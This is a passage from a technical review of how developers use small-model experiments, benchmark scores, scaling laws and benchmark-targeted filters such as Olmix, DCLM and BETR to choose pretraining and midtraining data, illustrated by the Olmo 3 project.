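Small models lack many of the abilities that developers want most. A model with 150 million weights solves almost no mathematics problems, whichever corpus it was trained on, so all 25 corpora look equally bad. The usual remedy is to measure how improbable the correct answer is under the model, in bits per byte, instead of grading the model's own answers. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign the correct solution a higher probability than another model does.

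Heineman and colleagues compared the two kinds of score. The table gives decision accuracy for using models with 150 million weights to predict the ranking of models with 1 billion, and signal-to-noise ratios for models with 1 billion weights.

| Benchmark | Decision accuracy, usual score (%) | Decision accuracy, bits per byte (%) | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
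| ARC Easy (science questions) | 93.0 | 93.0 | 21.0 | 64.6 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a text) | 74.3 | 95.3 | 11.8 | 14.9 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 73.3 | 72.7 | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55.0 | 80.0 | 5.5 | 48.0 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 68.3 | 95.3 | 2.0 | 41.8 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 46.0 | 76.7 | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| Minerva MATH (competition problems) | 51.0 | 90.0 | 1.9 | 88.6 |

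The gains are largest on tests that small models fail outright. With the usual scores, choosing a corpus by either mathematics test is no better than choosing at random.

However, Heineman and colleagues' formula scores small and large models in the same way, so the 90% for Minerva MATH means that bits per byte at the small size predicts bits per byte at the large size, not accuracy. Magnusson and colleagues had tried the harder task of predicting large models' accuracy from a probability measured on small ones. Using this measure raised decision accuracy on two programming tests from little better than guessing to about 80%. It hardly helped on two mathematics tests, where decision accuracy passed 80% only when they also scored the large models by probability.

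One likely reason is that models with 1 billion weights still solve few of these problems, so their accuracy ranking is mostly due to chance. On this evidence, bits per byte is a reliable way to find the corpus that makes written solutions to mathematics problems more probable. The evidence does not show whether a much larger model trained on that corpus would also solve more problems.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, get more information from the same kind of text by running a small model over an expert's worked solution and recording statistics at every token, such as whether the expert's next word is among the model's top few guesses and how uncertain the model is. They then average these statistics with different weights, for example counting rare words more heavily. On the DataDecide corpora, the best of these measures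 matched direct testing at predicting how the options would rank by the large models' accuracy, with roughly a ten-thousandth of the compute. An earlier method, from *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025), weights each token by the probability a stronger model assigns to it. Patel and colleagues need only the expert's text, so they can use solutions written by people.

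### How the Olmo 3 team built its tests

Ettinger and colleagues applied these findings in OlmoBaseEval, a suite of 43 tasks for making decisions during Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining. They used fewer than a quarter as many tasks for their previous model.

With that many tasks, a developer needs averages, so the team first had to decide which tasks to average together. It collected about 23,000 benchmark scores from 70 publicly available models and treated two tasks as similar if they ranked the models similarly. A clustering program merged the most similar tasks step by step until the team judged the groups to be the right size. The team then moved a few tasks by hand so that each group had a single format. This produced six groups: science multiple choice, other multiple choice, short written answers, mathematics, code, and filling gaps in code. The groups are about as broad as the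 changes the team makes to the training text. It might add more code, for instance, but not text for one particular code benchmark.

Next, the team used 25 small models of its own and the 70 outside models to check at which model sizes each test gives useful results. It then made two versions of the suite based on what it found. Base Easy measures bits per byte on the correct answers and is for experiments with models of up to about 1 billion weights, including the tiny models the team used to work out its mixture of sources. Base Main uses the ordinary scores and is for decisions about the final pretraining run and midtraining.

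Finally, the team measured signal and noise, using the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model with 13 billion weights and ten outside models trained with similar compute. It replaced its samples of 1,000 questions with the full sets. It dropped BoolQ because models tended to swing between mostly answering "yes" and mostly answering "no", which moves the score without any change in reading ability. It also removed CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict what a piece of code will output, from the code average. The team considered this ability relevant and unlike anything else in the suite, but the scores were so noisy that they would have obscured the other results. It set four more benchmarks aside for checking the finished model.

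These decisions made the scores more trustworthy and also changed what the scores could influence. When small models rank designs on a test no better than chance, selecting by that test is effectively random, and the ability it measures has little influence on the design. If two designs are equally likely to be the better one, a comparison with 95% decision accuracy provides about 0.7 bits of information about which is better. At 80% accuracy it provides about 0.3 bits, and at 55%, the figure for SocialIQA with ordinary scoring, it provides less than 0.01.

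Removing a noisy test from the average therefore loses less information than it seems to, since the test added little except error. But whether the ability it measured improves then depends on chance, or on what that ability shares with others that have a good test. For example, models that get better at writing code probably also get better at predicting what code will output. An ability unrelated to any that the suite tests well could get worse over a long series of sensible decisions without any score falling.

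If tests are too hard for small models, developers can return to them in midtraining, when they have a large model that gets some answers right. By then they have already chosen most of the pretraining text, and each further trial takes more compute. Scoring small models in bits per byte lets developers use these tests in early decisions, but it favors text that makes the reference answers more probable.

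### Comparing two checkpoints question by question

Decision accuracy describes how a procedure performs over many choices. A developer at work usually has two checkpoints and one difference between their scores, and has to decide whether to believe it. The olmo-eval software from Ai2 reports a minimum detectable effect alongside each score for this purpose. By the usual convention, it is the smallest true difference that a comparison would detect 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. *MedHELM* (2025), a suite of medical benchmarks, uses this formula:

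Minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ / √n

Here n is the number of questions and σ is the standard deviation, over questions, of the difference between the two models' scores.

Suppose an old and a new checkpoint answer the same 1,000 questions. Both are right on 560 and wrong on 330. Only the new one is right on 65, and only the old one on 45. The new checkpoint scores 62.5% and the old one 60.5%. They disagree on 11% of the questions, so σ is about √0.11, or 0.33, and the minimum detectable effect is about 2.9 points. The observed gain of 2 points is smaller than that, and its 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 4 points. The new checkpoint may well be better, but a test of this size can't confirm it.

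The comparison would be much weaker if the developer had only the two totals. The standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points instead of 1.05, and the minimum detectable effect would be about 6 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that matching the answers helps because models tend to find the same questions hard, so subtracting the scores question by question cancels much of the variation in difficulty. Questions that both checkpoints get right, or both get wrong, do not help to tell them apart. A smaller difference can therefore be stronger evidence than a larger one when the systems disagree less often. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares ways of answering questions about videos. It treats a gain of 3.0 points between two systems that rarely disagree as more informative than a gain of 3.5 points, on the same number of questions,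 between two that often disagree.

Small tests do poorly by this standard, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) warned. HumanEval, a popular programming test, has only 164 problems, so with the same 11% disagreement its minimum detectable effect is about 7 points. Large tests can also be less precise than they look if their questions come in groups. DROP's 9,622 questions are about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. Miller found that accounting for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

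None of these calculations includes the noise from training. A developer can use them to judge whether one checkpoint would beat another on more questions of the same kind, but not whether the new design was responsible, because a rerun of the old design might have produced an equally good checkpoint. Heineman and colleagues found that BoolQ has low noise from the choice of questions and high noise from training, so a developer could be confident of a difference on BoolQ that the next checkpoint would reverse.

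### How training settings can change the winner

DataDecide trained all models of a given size with the same settings, whichever corpus they used. This is common practice, but Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that each corpus should be judged by how well it does with the settings that suit it best, because in companies one team often chooses the corpus and another then tunes the settings for it.

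A small change in learning rate can reverse which dataset looks better. Wang and colleagues trained a 125-million-weight GPT-2 once on a web corpus called DCLM and once on a version with more of the repeated text removed. At one common learning rate, the original corpus gave the better model, both in loss and in average accuracy on five benchmarks, but at a slightly higher rate the other version did.

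They suggest a reason based on a single training step. If η is the learning rate, a step changes the loss on a validation text by approximately

−η (g_val · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

where g is the slope of the training loss, g_val is the slope of the validation loss, and H is the curvature of the validation loss. The first term measures how far the corpus moves the weights in a direction that also helps on the validation text. The second depends on the square of the learning rate and can reverse the order of two corpora once η is large enough. When η is tiny, only the first term matters.

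They therefore propose training the small models at a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. When they ranked 23 corpora by validation loss this way, the small GPT-2's ranking had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from models of 1 billion weights whose settings they had tuned for each corpus. A model that learns so slowly would probably score near chance on most benchmarks, so this method makes the choice of corpus more reliable by not using benchmark accuracy.

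Choices about architecture have a similar problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that small models are far more sensitive to their settings than large ones. When the researchers tried settings at random, 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million weights, and 28.1% did at 134 million. A developer who tries only a few settings at the small size may therefore reject a good architecture because of a bad learning rate. With 4 or 16 settings per size, the researchers could not find a dependable relation between size and loss. With 256, the relation was clear even for the smallest models, which train in under an hour on one processor.

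Their larger test models had only 268 million weights, and they assume that models with equal loss on the same training text have equal abilities. The results on piano music and grammar in the previous section are a reason for some caution about that assumption.

### Forecasting a score at full size

So far the small models have only had to put designs in order. Developers would also like to know what score a large model will reach, for instance to decide whether it is worth training. For this they fit scaling laws, which are curves that describe how performance changes with compute. A common method uses two curves, one from compute C to loss L and one from loss to accuracy:

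L(C) = A / C^α + E

Acc(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

In the first equation, loss falls smoothly towards a floor E. In the second, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, staying near chance until the loss is low enough, then rising and levelling off. The remaining letters are constants that the developer fits to the small models.

Forecasts of loss can be very accurate. The model card for *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, one of the Marin project's Delphi series of models, reports the result of a forecast that the project registered in advance. The forecast predicted the loss of a model with 25 billion weights to within 0.2%, using models that took at most one three-hundredth of its compute.

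Benchmark scores are harder to forecast than loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. Comparisons between training corpora can also depend on which text developers use to measure loss. On a conversational question-answering test, one training corpus looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on program code.

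When Heineman and colleagues predicted the scores of a model with 13 billion weights, the relative error was 0.4% on SocialIQA, 4.3% on MMLU and 38.6% on GSM8K. Using bits per byte reduced the GSM8K error to 5.9% but raised the error on Jeopardy questions from 3.5% to 18.6%. Noisy tests generally had larger errors, as expected, since random variation in a score limits how precisely it can be reliably predicted.

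A more flexible curve helps somewhat. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network whose inputs are a model's past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. An error of two points is good for a forecast, but two candidate corpora may well differ by less. In DataDecide, none of eight ways of fitting scaling laws chose corpora better than ranking models of one size with the same compute. Scaling laws should have an advantage, because they can predict that one corpus will later overtake another, which a ranking at one size can't do. Errors in the fitted curves seem to have cancelled that advantage.

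The hardest case is again the test on which every small model scores near zero, because there is no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, deal with it by making the test easier in small steps. They show the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of the words hidden, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help H, even in models that solve nothing without it, and extra help acts much like extra size. The researchers fit one S-shaped curve to both:

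Accuracy = l + (u − l) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

In this formula, C is the logarithm of compute, σ is the S-shaped function, and l and u are the lowest and highest accuracy. Another constant sets a minimum score. To predict a large model's ordinary score, they enter its compute and set H to zero.

The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. An ordinary scaling law fitted to models with at most a thousandth of that model's compute underpredicted the score by 13 points, and adding models with up to a tenth of the compute only reduced the error to 12 points. With hints from a stronger model, the forecast from the smallest models was within 3 points of the actual score. Across several families of models and three hard benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

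The method requires worked solutions or a strong model to supply the hints. It forecasts how a single training recipe will perform at larger scales, so it does not directly show which of two corpora to choose. But hints do make it easier to tell similar models apart. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked nearly equal models as accurately with one hinted answer per problem as with five ordinary answers.

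## Choosing training text by its effect on scores

The researchers in the previous section compared existing corpora. Developers can also use benchmark scores to build a corpus, either by setting how much text comes from each source or by choosing which of several billion web pages to keep. These methods differ mainly in how directly they use the benchmark.

### Solving for a mixture

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues sorted their pretraining text into domains, such as web pages about politics or files of Python code. A mixture is a list of proportions, one for each domain, that add up to 1. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method the team developed to choose the proportions.

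The team first trains a swarm, a set of small models that differ only in their mixture. The mixtures are random but centred on the domains' natural proportions. For Olmo 3, each model had 30 million weights and trained on 3 billion tokens. The team used about five models per domain, so the 24 topics of its web pages would need around 120. Training 120 such models would take less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used for the final 32-billion-weight model. The team scores every model in bits per byte.

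Next, the team fits a separate equation for each test. Chen and colleagues got the best results overall from log-linear equations, in which the prediction for test i has roughly this form:

Predicted bits per byte = cᵢ + exp(tᵢ₁p₁ + tᵢ₂p₂ + … + tᵢₘpₘ)

Here pⱼ is the share of domain j, and the other letters are constants that the team fits to the swarm's scores. The lower tᵢⱼ is relative to the constants for the other domains, the more domain j helps on test i.

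Finally, a program searches for the mixture with the lowest average prediction over all tests, within the limits of the available text. If domain j has Nⱼ tokens, the training run takes R tokens, and no text may appear more than r times, then pⱼ can be at most rNⱼ/R. The Olmo team set r at roughly 4 to 7 because further repetition brings little benefit.

A small invented case shows what happens when tests disagree. A developer has two sources, ordinary web pages and program code, and two tests, science questions and programming problems. After training nine small models with different shares of code, x, the developer fits these curves:

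Science = 0.8 + 0.1 e^(2x)

Programming = 0.5 + 0.7 e^(−4x)

More code makes the model worse at science and better at programming. The average is lowest where a little more code would raise the science curve as fast as it lowers the programming curve. That happens when 0.2 e^(2x) = 2.8 e^(−4x), so e^(6x) = 14 and x = 0.44. But suppose the full training run takes 1 trillion tokens, and the developer has only 60 billion tokens of code and can use each token at most four times. Code can then fill at most 24% of the corpus. The average is still falling at 24%, so that is the best permitted choice.

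| Share of code | Science | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (natural proportion) | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 24% (best within the limit) | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 44% (best without a limit) | 1.04 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 56% | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.84 |

The last row applies to a developer who adds a second programming test with the same curve as the first. Programming then counts for two thirds of the average, and the best share of code without a limit rises from 44% to 56%, although neither the sources nor the models have changed. Ettinger and colleagues saw the same effect with real text: when they switched to a set of tests that emphasised general questions, mathematics or programming, their method produced a mixture that favoured that ability.

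With the usual tests, the method sharply increased the share of web pages about science, mathematics, technology and software. Models with 1 billion weights improved by 0.056 bits per byte on average when trained on the new mixture instead of the natural one, and by 0.209 on the test where they improved most. They got worse on 13 of 54 tests, though never by more than 0.035.

The final corpus also differs a good deal from the text the team collected. Web pages about mathematics rose from 0.4% of the tokens to 2.6%, and each page appears about four and a half times on average. Code rose from 1.5% to 6.9%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks stayed at 0.04%, and the team left out about a third of their text, although many people would have guessed that these sources were especially valuable.

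The small models can be too small to predict reliably how mixtures will rank when used to train larger models. Chen and colleagues trained models of several sizes on the same mixtures as models with 1 billion weights and compared the resulting rankings of the mixtures. The rank correlation with the 1-billion-weight models was above 0.89 for models with at least 15 million weights but only 0.73 for models with 1 million, the size recommended for an earlier method, RegMix.

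### Updating the mixture as sources change

Developers rarely have all their text at the start. Ai2, for example, finished preparing its academic PDFs long after its web pages. Repeating the whole procedure after every change would take a lot of compute, because the number of small models it requires grows in proportion to the number of domains.

The Olmo team addressed this with conditional mixing, which treats the existing mixture as a single domain with fixed internal proportions and mixes it with the new domains. Suppose a team has settled the proportions of 24 web topics and wants to add 24 topics of PDFs. Starting again means mixing 48 domains, while conditional mixing involves only 25. Chen and colleagues use three models per domain plus three more, so starting again takes 147 models and conditional mixing takes 78.

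They tested the idea on a sequence of five changes that ended with 64 domains. Reusing old proportions wherever possible improved the results of 1-billion-weight models by 11.6% over the natural mixture. This was 95% of the gain from recomputing every proportion, and it required 74% fewer small models. Recomputing the proportions of a few old domains as well achieved 98% of the gain, with 67% fewer small models than full recomputation.

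The shortcut works less well when old and new domains affect the same tests. For example, if a team adds academic papers on mathematics, web pages about mathematics may become less useful, but the team can't reduce them relative to other web pages without revising the old mixture. An early decision can therefore remain in place after the evidence for it no longer applies. Ettinger and colleagues used an older public corpus to make their first decisions about web topics, because their own was not ready, and expected the preferences to carry over.

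### Quality filters refined by trial

To separate a good page about software from a bad one, developers use a quality filter, a program that scores each document so that they can discard the ones with low scores. Setting the proportions of whole domains cannot make this distinction. The filter needs a definition of quality, and one influential definition came from benchmark results.

The team behind DCLM, a 2024 project on building web corpora, used fastText, a simple classifier that scores a document from the words and short phrases in it. They trained the classifier on examples of text to keep and examples of ordinary web text. The examples to keep came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers for chatbots, and from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Neither is an obvious standard of good writing. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues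 (2025) report in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* that the DCLM team found this combination by choosing candidates by hand and systematically testing them against benchmarks.

DCLM's filter has a large effect, but it helps with some abilities much more than others. Mizrahi and colleagues trained models with 7 billion weights on 140 billion tokens, drawn either from an unfiltered pool of web text or from the tenth of it that the filter scored highest. Filtering raised the average score on ten standard benchmarks from 56.0 to 61.0. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the score rose from 27.4, barely above guessing, to 52.8, although nobody designed the filter for exam questions in particular. On PIQA, which tests physical common sense, the score fell slightly, from 78.2 to 77.7.

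Other sensible definitions of quality can do badly. Mizrahi and colleagues used their own ranking method to test several collections as the standard of good text. Wikipedia gave an average score of 55.9, no better than the unfiltered pool, and program code from GitHub gave 52.3. OpenHermes and ELI5 gave 60.2, and a collection of computer-generated mathematics exercises gave 60.4. This order seems hard to predict without running the trials.

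Choosing among a handful of collections uses very little information from the benchmarks, but the classifier then applies that choice to billions of documents, and other teams may adopt it. To select web pages for Olmo 3 in 2025, Ettinger and colleagues used the same two collections, which another team had chosen through trials for a 2024 corpus, and added two sets of chatbot conversations. They divided the pages on each topic into 20 tiers by the classifier's score, dropped the lowest tiers and repeated the highest up to seven times.

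### Ranking documents by likeness to benchmark questions

The DCLM team used benchmarks to check its guesses about good text. Mizrahi and colleagues tested a method that drops the guesses and compares documents directly with benchmark questions. They called it benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR.

Many benchmarks come with a training set, a batch of practice questions separate from the test. Mizrahi and colleagues took more than 14,000 practice questions with their answers, in equal numbers from each of the ten benchmarks, and a sample of 10 million web documents. An embedding model turned each question and each document into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content got similar lists. For each question, a program then ranked all 10 million documents by similarity. A document's score depends on its best rank for any question:

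Score of document j = max over i of v(rᵢⱼ)

Here rᵢⱼ is the rank of document j for question i, and v is a function that gives higher values to better ranks. A page about photosynthesis that is the 50th closest document to one science question gets a high score even if it has nothing to do with the other questions. When the researchers rewarded closeness to many questions instead, the resulting model's average benchmark score fell from 62.2 to 58.2.

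Comparing billions of documents with every question would take too much computing, so the researchers trained a fastText classifier to recognise the top tenth of the sample. They then ran it on the whole pool and kept the highest-scoring documents, normally 10% of the tokens. To reach the top tenth, a document had to be among the 200 or so closest to at least one question. Even these documents were only moderately similar to the questions, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical lists.

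Mizrahi and colleagues also tried a simpler approach, training a classifier to tell benchmark questions from web pages. The classifier was right 99.5% of the time, but training on the text it selected gave an average benchmark score of 59.7, against 62.3 for BETR. It may have learned to recognise the format of a test question rather than its subject. The researchers suggest that BETR's harder task of spotting the top tenth of documents leads its classifier to learn more useful features.

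To compare BETR with other filters, the researchers trained 53 models on each of 11 corpora. The models had between 50 million and 6.6 billion weights and took roughly 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations to train. The researchers then fitted scaling curves for each corpus and used them to estimate compute multipliers. A multiplier of 2 means the other method needs twice as much compute to reach the same score. BETR's multiplier over DCLM's filter was 1.8 on one pool of web text and 2.5 on another, which the researchers summarise as 2.1. Its multiplier over no filter was 4.7 on both pools. In each pool, BETR beat the alternatives on nine of the ten benchmarks.

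The benefit varied greatly between benchmarks. On one pool, the multiplier over unfiltered text was 10.4 for ARC Easy, the school science questions, but only 1.8 for WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that selection works best when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in certain documents. Pages about photosynthesis, for example, are easy to find, but almost any page gives some practice with pronouns.

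How much text to keep depends on the size of the model. With about 10²⁰ operations, models did best on the top 3% of the pool, and the fitted curves put the best choice at around 30% for 10²³ operations. The researchers describe the trend with a power law:

Best share to keep (%) = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

C is the number of operations, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the best share by about 1.8. The trend on the other pool was in the same direction but weaker, with a predicted share of only 10% at 10²³ operations. Both figures extrapolate beyond the models in the fit. A developer who tunes the threshold on small models, as the previous section described for other choices, will probably discard too much text for a large one.

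A strict filter also leaves too little text for the largest training runs. The top 10% of the second pool is 630 billion tokens, while large commercial models train on more than 15 trillion. Reaching that total would mean repeating the selection about 24 times, well beyond the Olmo team's limit.

### The cost of aiming at one benchmark

Mizrahi and colleagues then used BETR to build specialist models. They selected text for one benchmark at a time, trained a model with 7 billion weights on 140 billion tokens of it, and tested the model on all ten benchmarks. The table shows four of these specialists and the general alternatives.

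| Text selected for | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | WinoGrande | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unfiltered) | 56.1 | 27.4 | 33.7 | 68.4 | 56.0 |
| DCLM's filter | 57.0 | 52.8 | 35.7 | 71.4 | 61.0 |
| HellaSwag only | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 69.0 | 54.1 |
| MMLU only | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 69.7 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA only | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 65.7 | 58.7 |
| WinoGrande only | 59.8 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 72.2 | 54.6 |
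| All ten benchmarks | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 71.0 | 62.3 |
| 39 other benchmarks | 55.0 | 53.3 | 38.3 | 68.4 | 60.9 |

Each specialist scored higher than the other specialists on its own benchmark, except for a tie for first on Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage. Developers can therefore steer a model quite precisely just by choosing which web pages to keep. But scores on other benchmarks can fall. The HellaSwag specialist correctly answers fewer than half as many trivia questions as the model trained on unfiltered text, and five of the ten specialists have a lower average score than that model.

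Selecting training text for a benchmark does not always raise the score on that benchmark. The MMLU specialist scored 53.0 on MMLU, compared with 52.8 for DCLM's filter and 53.3 for the selection aimed at 39 other benchmarks. Repeated runs vary by about 1.1 points on MMLU, so these three scores are effectively equal. The specialist lost several points on HellaSwag and TriviaQA without a measurable gain on MMLU. On TriviaQA, however, the TriviaQA specialist scored 13 points higher than DCLM's filter, and no general selection came close.

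Selecting for all ten benchmarks together avoids most of these conflicts, but the gains don't carry over to other benchmarks. Mizrahi and colleagues tested this with a longer run of 1.4 trillion tokens and 39 other benchmarks, including law-school entrance questions, logic puzzles and reading tests. On the first pool, this selection beat DCLM's filter by 1.7 points on the ten standard benchmarks. On the other 39, it averaged 44.2, the same as unfiltered text and 2.1 points below DCLM's filter.

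### Whether this is teaching to the test

Mizrahi and colleagues select text for its likeness to benchmark questions and then report higher scores on the same benchmarks, which sounds like teaching to the test. As a precaution, they used practice questions rather than test questions, except for Lambada, which has only a test set that they split. In the first pool, they also removed web text that matched test questions word for word, along with up to 200 characters on either side of each match. They could not do this for the second pool, where a language model had rephrased some of the text.

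They also measured how much the precautions changed the average score. Selecting training text with the test questions gave an average of 62.4, compared with 62.3 with practice questions. Leaving the matching passages in the text gave 62.5, compared with 62.3 without them. These differences are within the noise between runs, so leaked answers do not explain BETR's gains.

But the first comparison also shows that keeping test questions out of the selection achieves little. The practice questions are so similar to the test questions that selecting with them yields equally useful text. The model never trains on the answers, but the developer has still chosen its training text to suit one particular test.

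A better answer to the objection comes from the experiment in which the researchers selected text for the 39 other benchmarks and tested on the original ten, without adjusting anything after seeing the results. Compared with unfiltered text, this selection had compute multipliers of 3.1 and 3.0 on the two pools, while DCLM's filter had 2.6 and 1.9. In the longer runs, it led DCLM's filter by 0.2 points on one pool, which is within the noise, and by 0.7 on the other. Resemblance to benchmark questions is thus a reasonable guide to generally useful text, though the advantage is much smaller than the headline figure of 2.1, which comes from testing on the same benchmarks used to select the text.

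This seems to work because the targets are varied. Selecting for five benchmarks was no better than selecting for one, but scores on the original ten rose steadily as the researchers added more targets. Some of the 39 targets also closely resemble the ten. For example, CommonsenseQA tests everyday reasoning, as HellaSwag and PIQA do, so the ten did not test entirely new skills.

Even the broad selection made some abilities worse. On the first pool, its compute multipliers were 0.7 on HellaSwag and 0.5 on PIQA, so a developer training on the selected text would need about twice as much compute to reach the same PIQA score as with unfiltered text.

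DCLM's filter did almost as well as this selection on the 39 benchmarks, scoring 46.3 against 46.4 on the first pool. The 39 come from the DCLM project's own test suite, so its team had probably refined the filter on some of them. The two methods reached these scores with largely different text, as only 32% of the documents they selected were the same. BETR's two selections, for the ten benchmarks and for the 39, overlapped more, at 47%, yet produced models with clearly different strengths. Apparently, good filters do not all converge on the same body of high-quality text. Many corpora would allow a developer to reach a given target score, and they may well differ in ways that no benchmark in use would reveal.

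Mizrahi and colleagues worked only with English web text, and they did not check whether the gains survive post-training.

### Selecting by neurons and at every training step

Two methods from 2026 replace BETR's comparison of embeddings with signals from inside a language model. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) starts from the worry that embeddings mix up what a text is about with how it is written. Its method runs each document through an existing model and records which neurons contribute most to the output of their layer, about 0.3% of the neurons in each layer. It does the same for the practice questions of a benchmark. A document ranks highly if it activates the same neurons as those questions. For two texts with sets of neurons A and B, the similarity is

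Similarity = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

so it is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing.

The researchers tested this on six benchmarks with models of 1.2 billion weights and 30 billion training tokens. Models trained on text chosen for a single benchmark averaged 49.8% on that benchmark, compared with 48.8% for BETR and 44.9% for text chosen at random. To test whether the neurons matter, the researchers switched off 0.12% of the neurons in the existing model. Its average accuracy fell from 60.6% to 37.1% when they picked the neurons by their method and hardly changed when they picked them at random. This shows that the neurons are important to the model, but neurons that matter for every kind of text would produce the same drop. A separate analysis supports the link between neurons and particular tasks, since texts from the same dataset tended to activate similar sets of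 neurons.

When one model had to serve all six benchmarks, the neuron method averaged 48.5% and BETR 44.4%, slightly worse than random text. This contradicts the results of Mizrahi and colleagues, whose joint selection had the best average of all. The results probably differ because the neuron researchers chose a sixth of the text separately for each benchmark and merged the pieces without removing duplicates, whereas Mizrahi and colleagues ranked documents against all the questions at once. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the effect of merging than about BETR.

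Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *OPUS*, make the selection during training. At each step, their program looks at a batch of candidate texts and estimates how each would change the weights. It prefers texts that would move the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on a small reference collection. This collection consists of 30 million tokens of ordinary pretraining documents, the ones most similar to benchmark questions. The utility of a text z is

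U(z) = η (u · g) − η² (u · G)

where η is the learning rate, u is the change that z would cause, g is the slope of the loss on the reference collection, and G is the sum of the changes from texts already chosen for this step. The second term lowers the utility of a text that would repeat what the others already do. The program then draws texts at random, with higher probability for higher utility, so that a noisy estimate of g does not dictate the whole choice.

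Here the benchmark influences every training step, though still indirectly, through the loss on similar text, whereas in the formulas at the start it influenced the weights only through the design. Wang and colleagues compress the slopes to 8,192 numbers per layer to make the calculation practical, and report 4.7% extra compute.

The OPUS paper reports an average gain of 2.2 points over random selection on ten benchmarks, but the gain is uneven. In one set of runs with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the average score was 41.75 with OPUS and 40.29 with random text. About four fifths of that difference comes from WSC, a test with 104 pronoun questions, where the score rose from 36.5% to 48.1%. That is a difference of 12 questions, and both scores are below the 50% expected from guessing between the two options. On the other nine benchmarks, the average gain was 0.3 points. The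 results for the smaller GPT-2 Large, trained with AdamW, a common optimiser, are more convincing. OPUS averaged 41.43 and random text 39.29, with gains on nine of the ten benchmarks, and random text reached only 39.60 with twice as many tokens.

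## Training on tasks that resemble the benchmark

BETR uses benchmark questions only to select web pages that people wrote for other purposes. After pretraining, developers also train models directly on questions and answers, and a small amount of this text can raise a score more than trillions of tokens of web pages did.

### Why Olmo 3 saves questions and answers for midtraining

Ettinger and colleagues keep what they call task data (questions with answers, chat exchanges and similar material) out of pretraining for two reasons. First, a source has to be large to matter among 5.9 trillion tokens, and task data rarely is, even when a language model writes more of it. Second, task data has a large effect on scores. If one of two web corpora happened to include a few million quiz questions, it could score higher on exam benchmarks even if the rest of its text were worse.

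Midtraining gives an idea of how large the effect is. The Olmo 3 model with 7 billion weights finished pretraining with an average of 23.5 on three mathematics benchmarks. After midtraining on another 100 billion tokens, its average was 59.8. Further training on any good text might have produced part of that rise, but the team also tried midtraining mixes that left out one kind of task data or another:

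| Midtraining mix | Mathematics | Code | Multiple choice outside science | Short written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematics, code or worked reasoning | 27.5 | 11.9 | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| No general questions or instructions | 60.8 | 35.6 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Final mix | 57.3 | 31.2 | 77.4 | 73.1 |

All three runs used the same number of tokens, so most of the gain in mathematics must come from the task data. The final mix gives up a few points in mathematics and code to avoid losing seven or eight on general questions.

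To choose the sources for the mix, the team ran short trials called microanneals. In a standard trial, they continued training a pretrained model on 5 billion tokens from the new source and 5 billion tokens of web pages, then compared the result with a model trained on 10 billion tokens of web pages. For mathematics alone, they ran 80 trials on 25 sources and kept five.

One of the five, TinyMATH, comes almost directly from a benchmark. MATH is a collection of competition problems that includes 7,500 practice problems separate from its test. For each practice problem, the team had a language model write 100 similar ones, then produce solutions as Python code and as conversations about the code. This produced 1.14 billion tokens, which would have made up about 0.02% of the pretraining text. In a trial, training on them raised the score on MATH by 13.2 points and on GSM8K, a benchmark of arithmetic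 word problems, by 13.9. The similar gain on GSM8K suggests that the model learned more than the style of one benchmark. However, the team measured both gains against the model as it was before the trial, not against a model trained on web pages instead, so the new problems may not account for all of the improvement.

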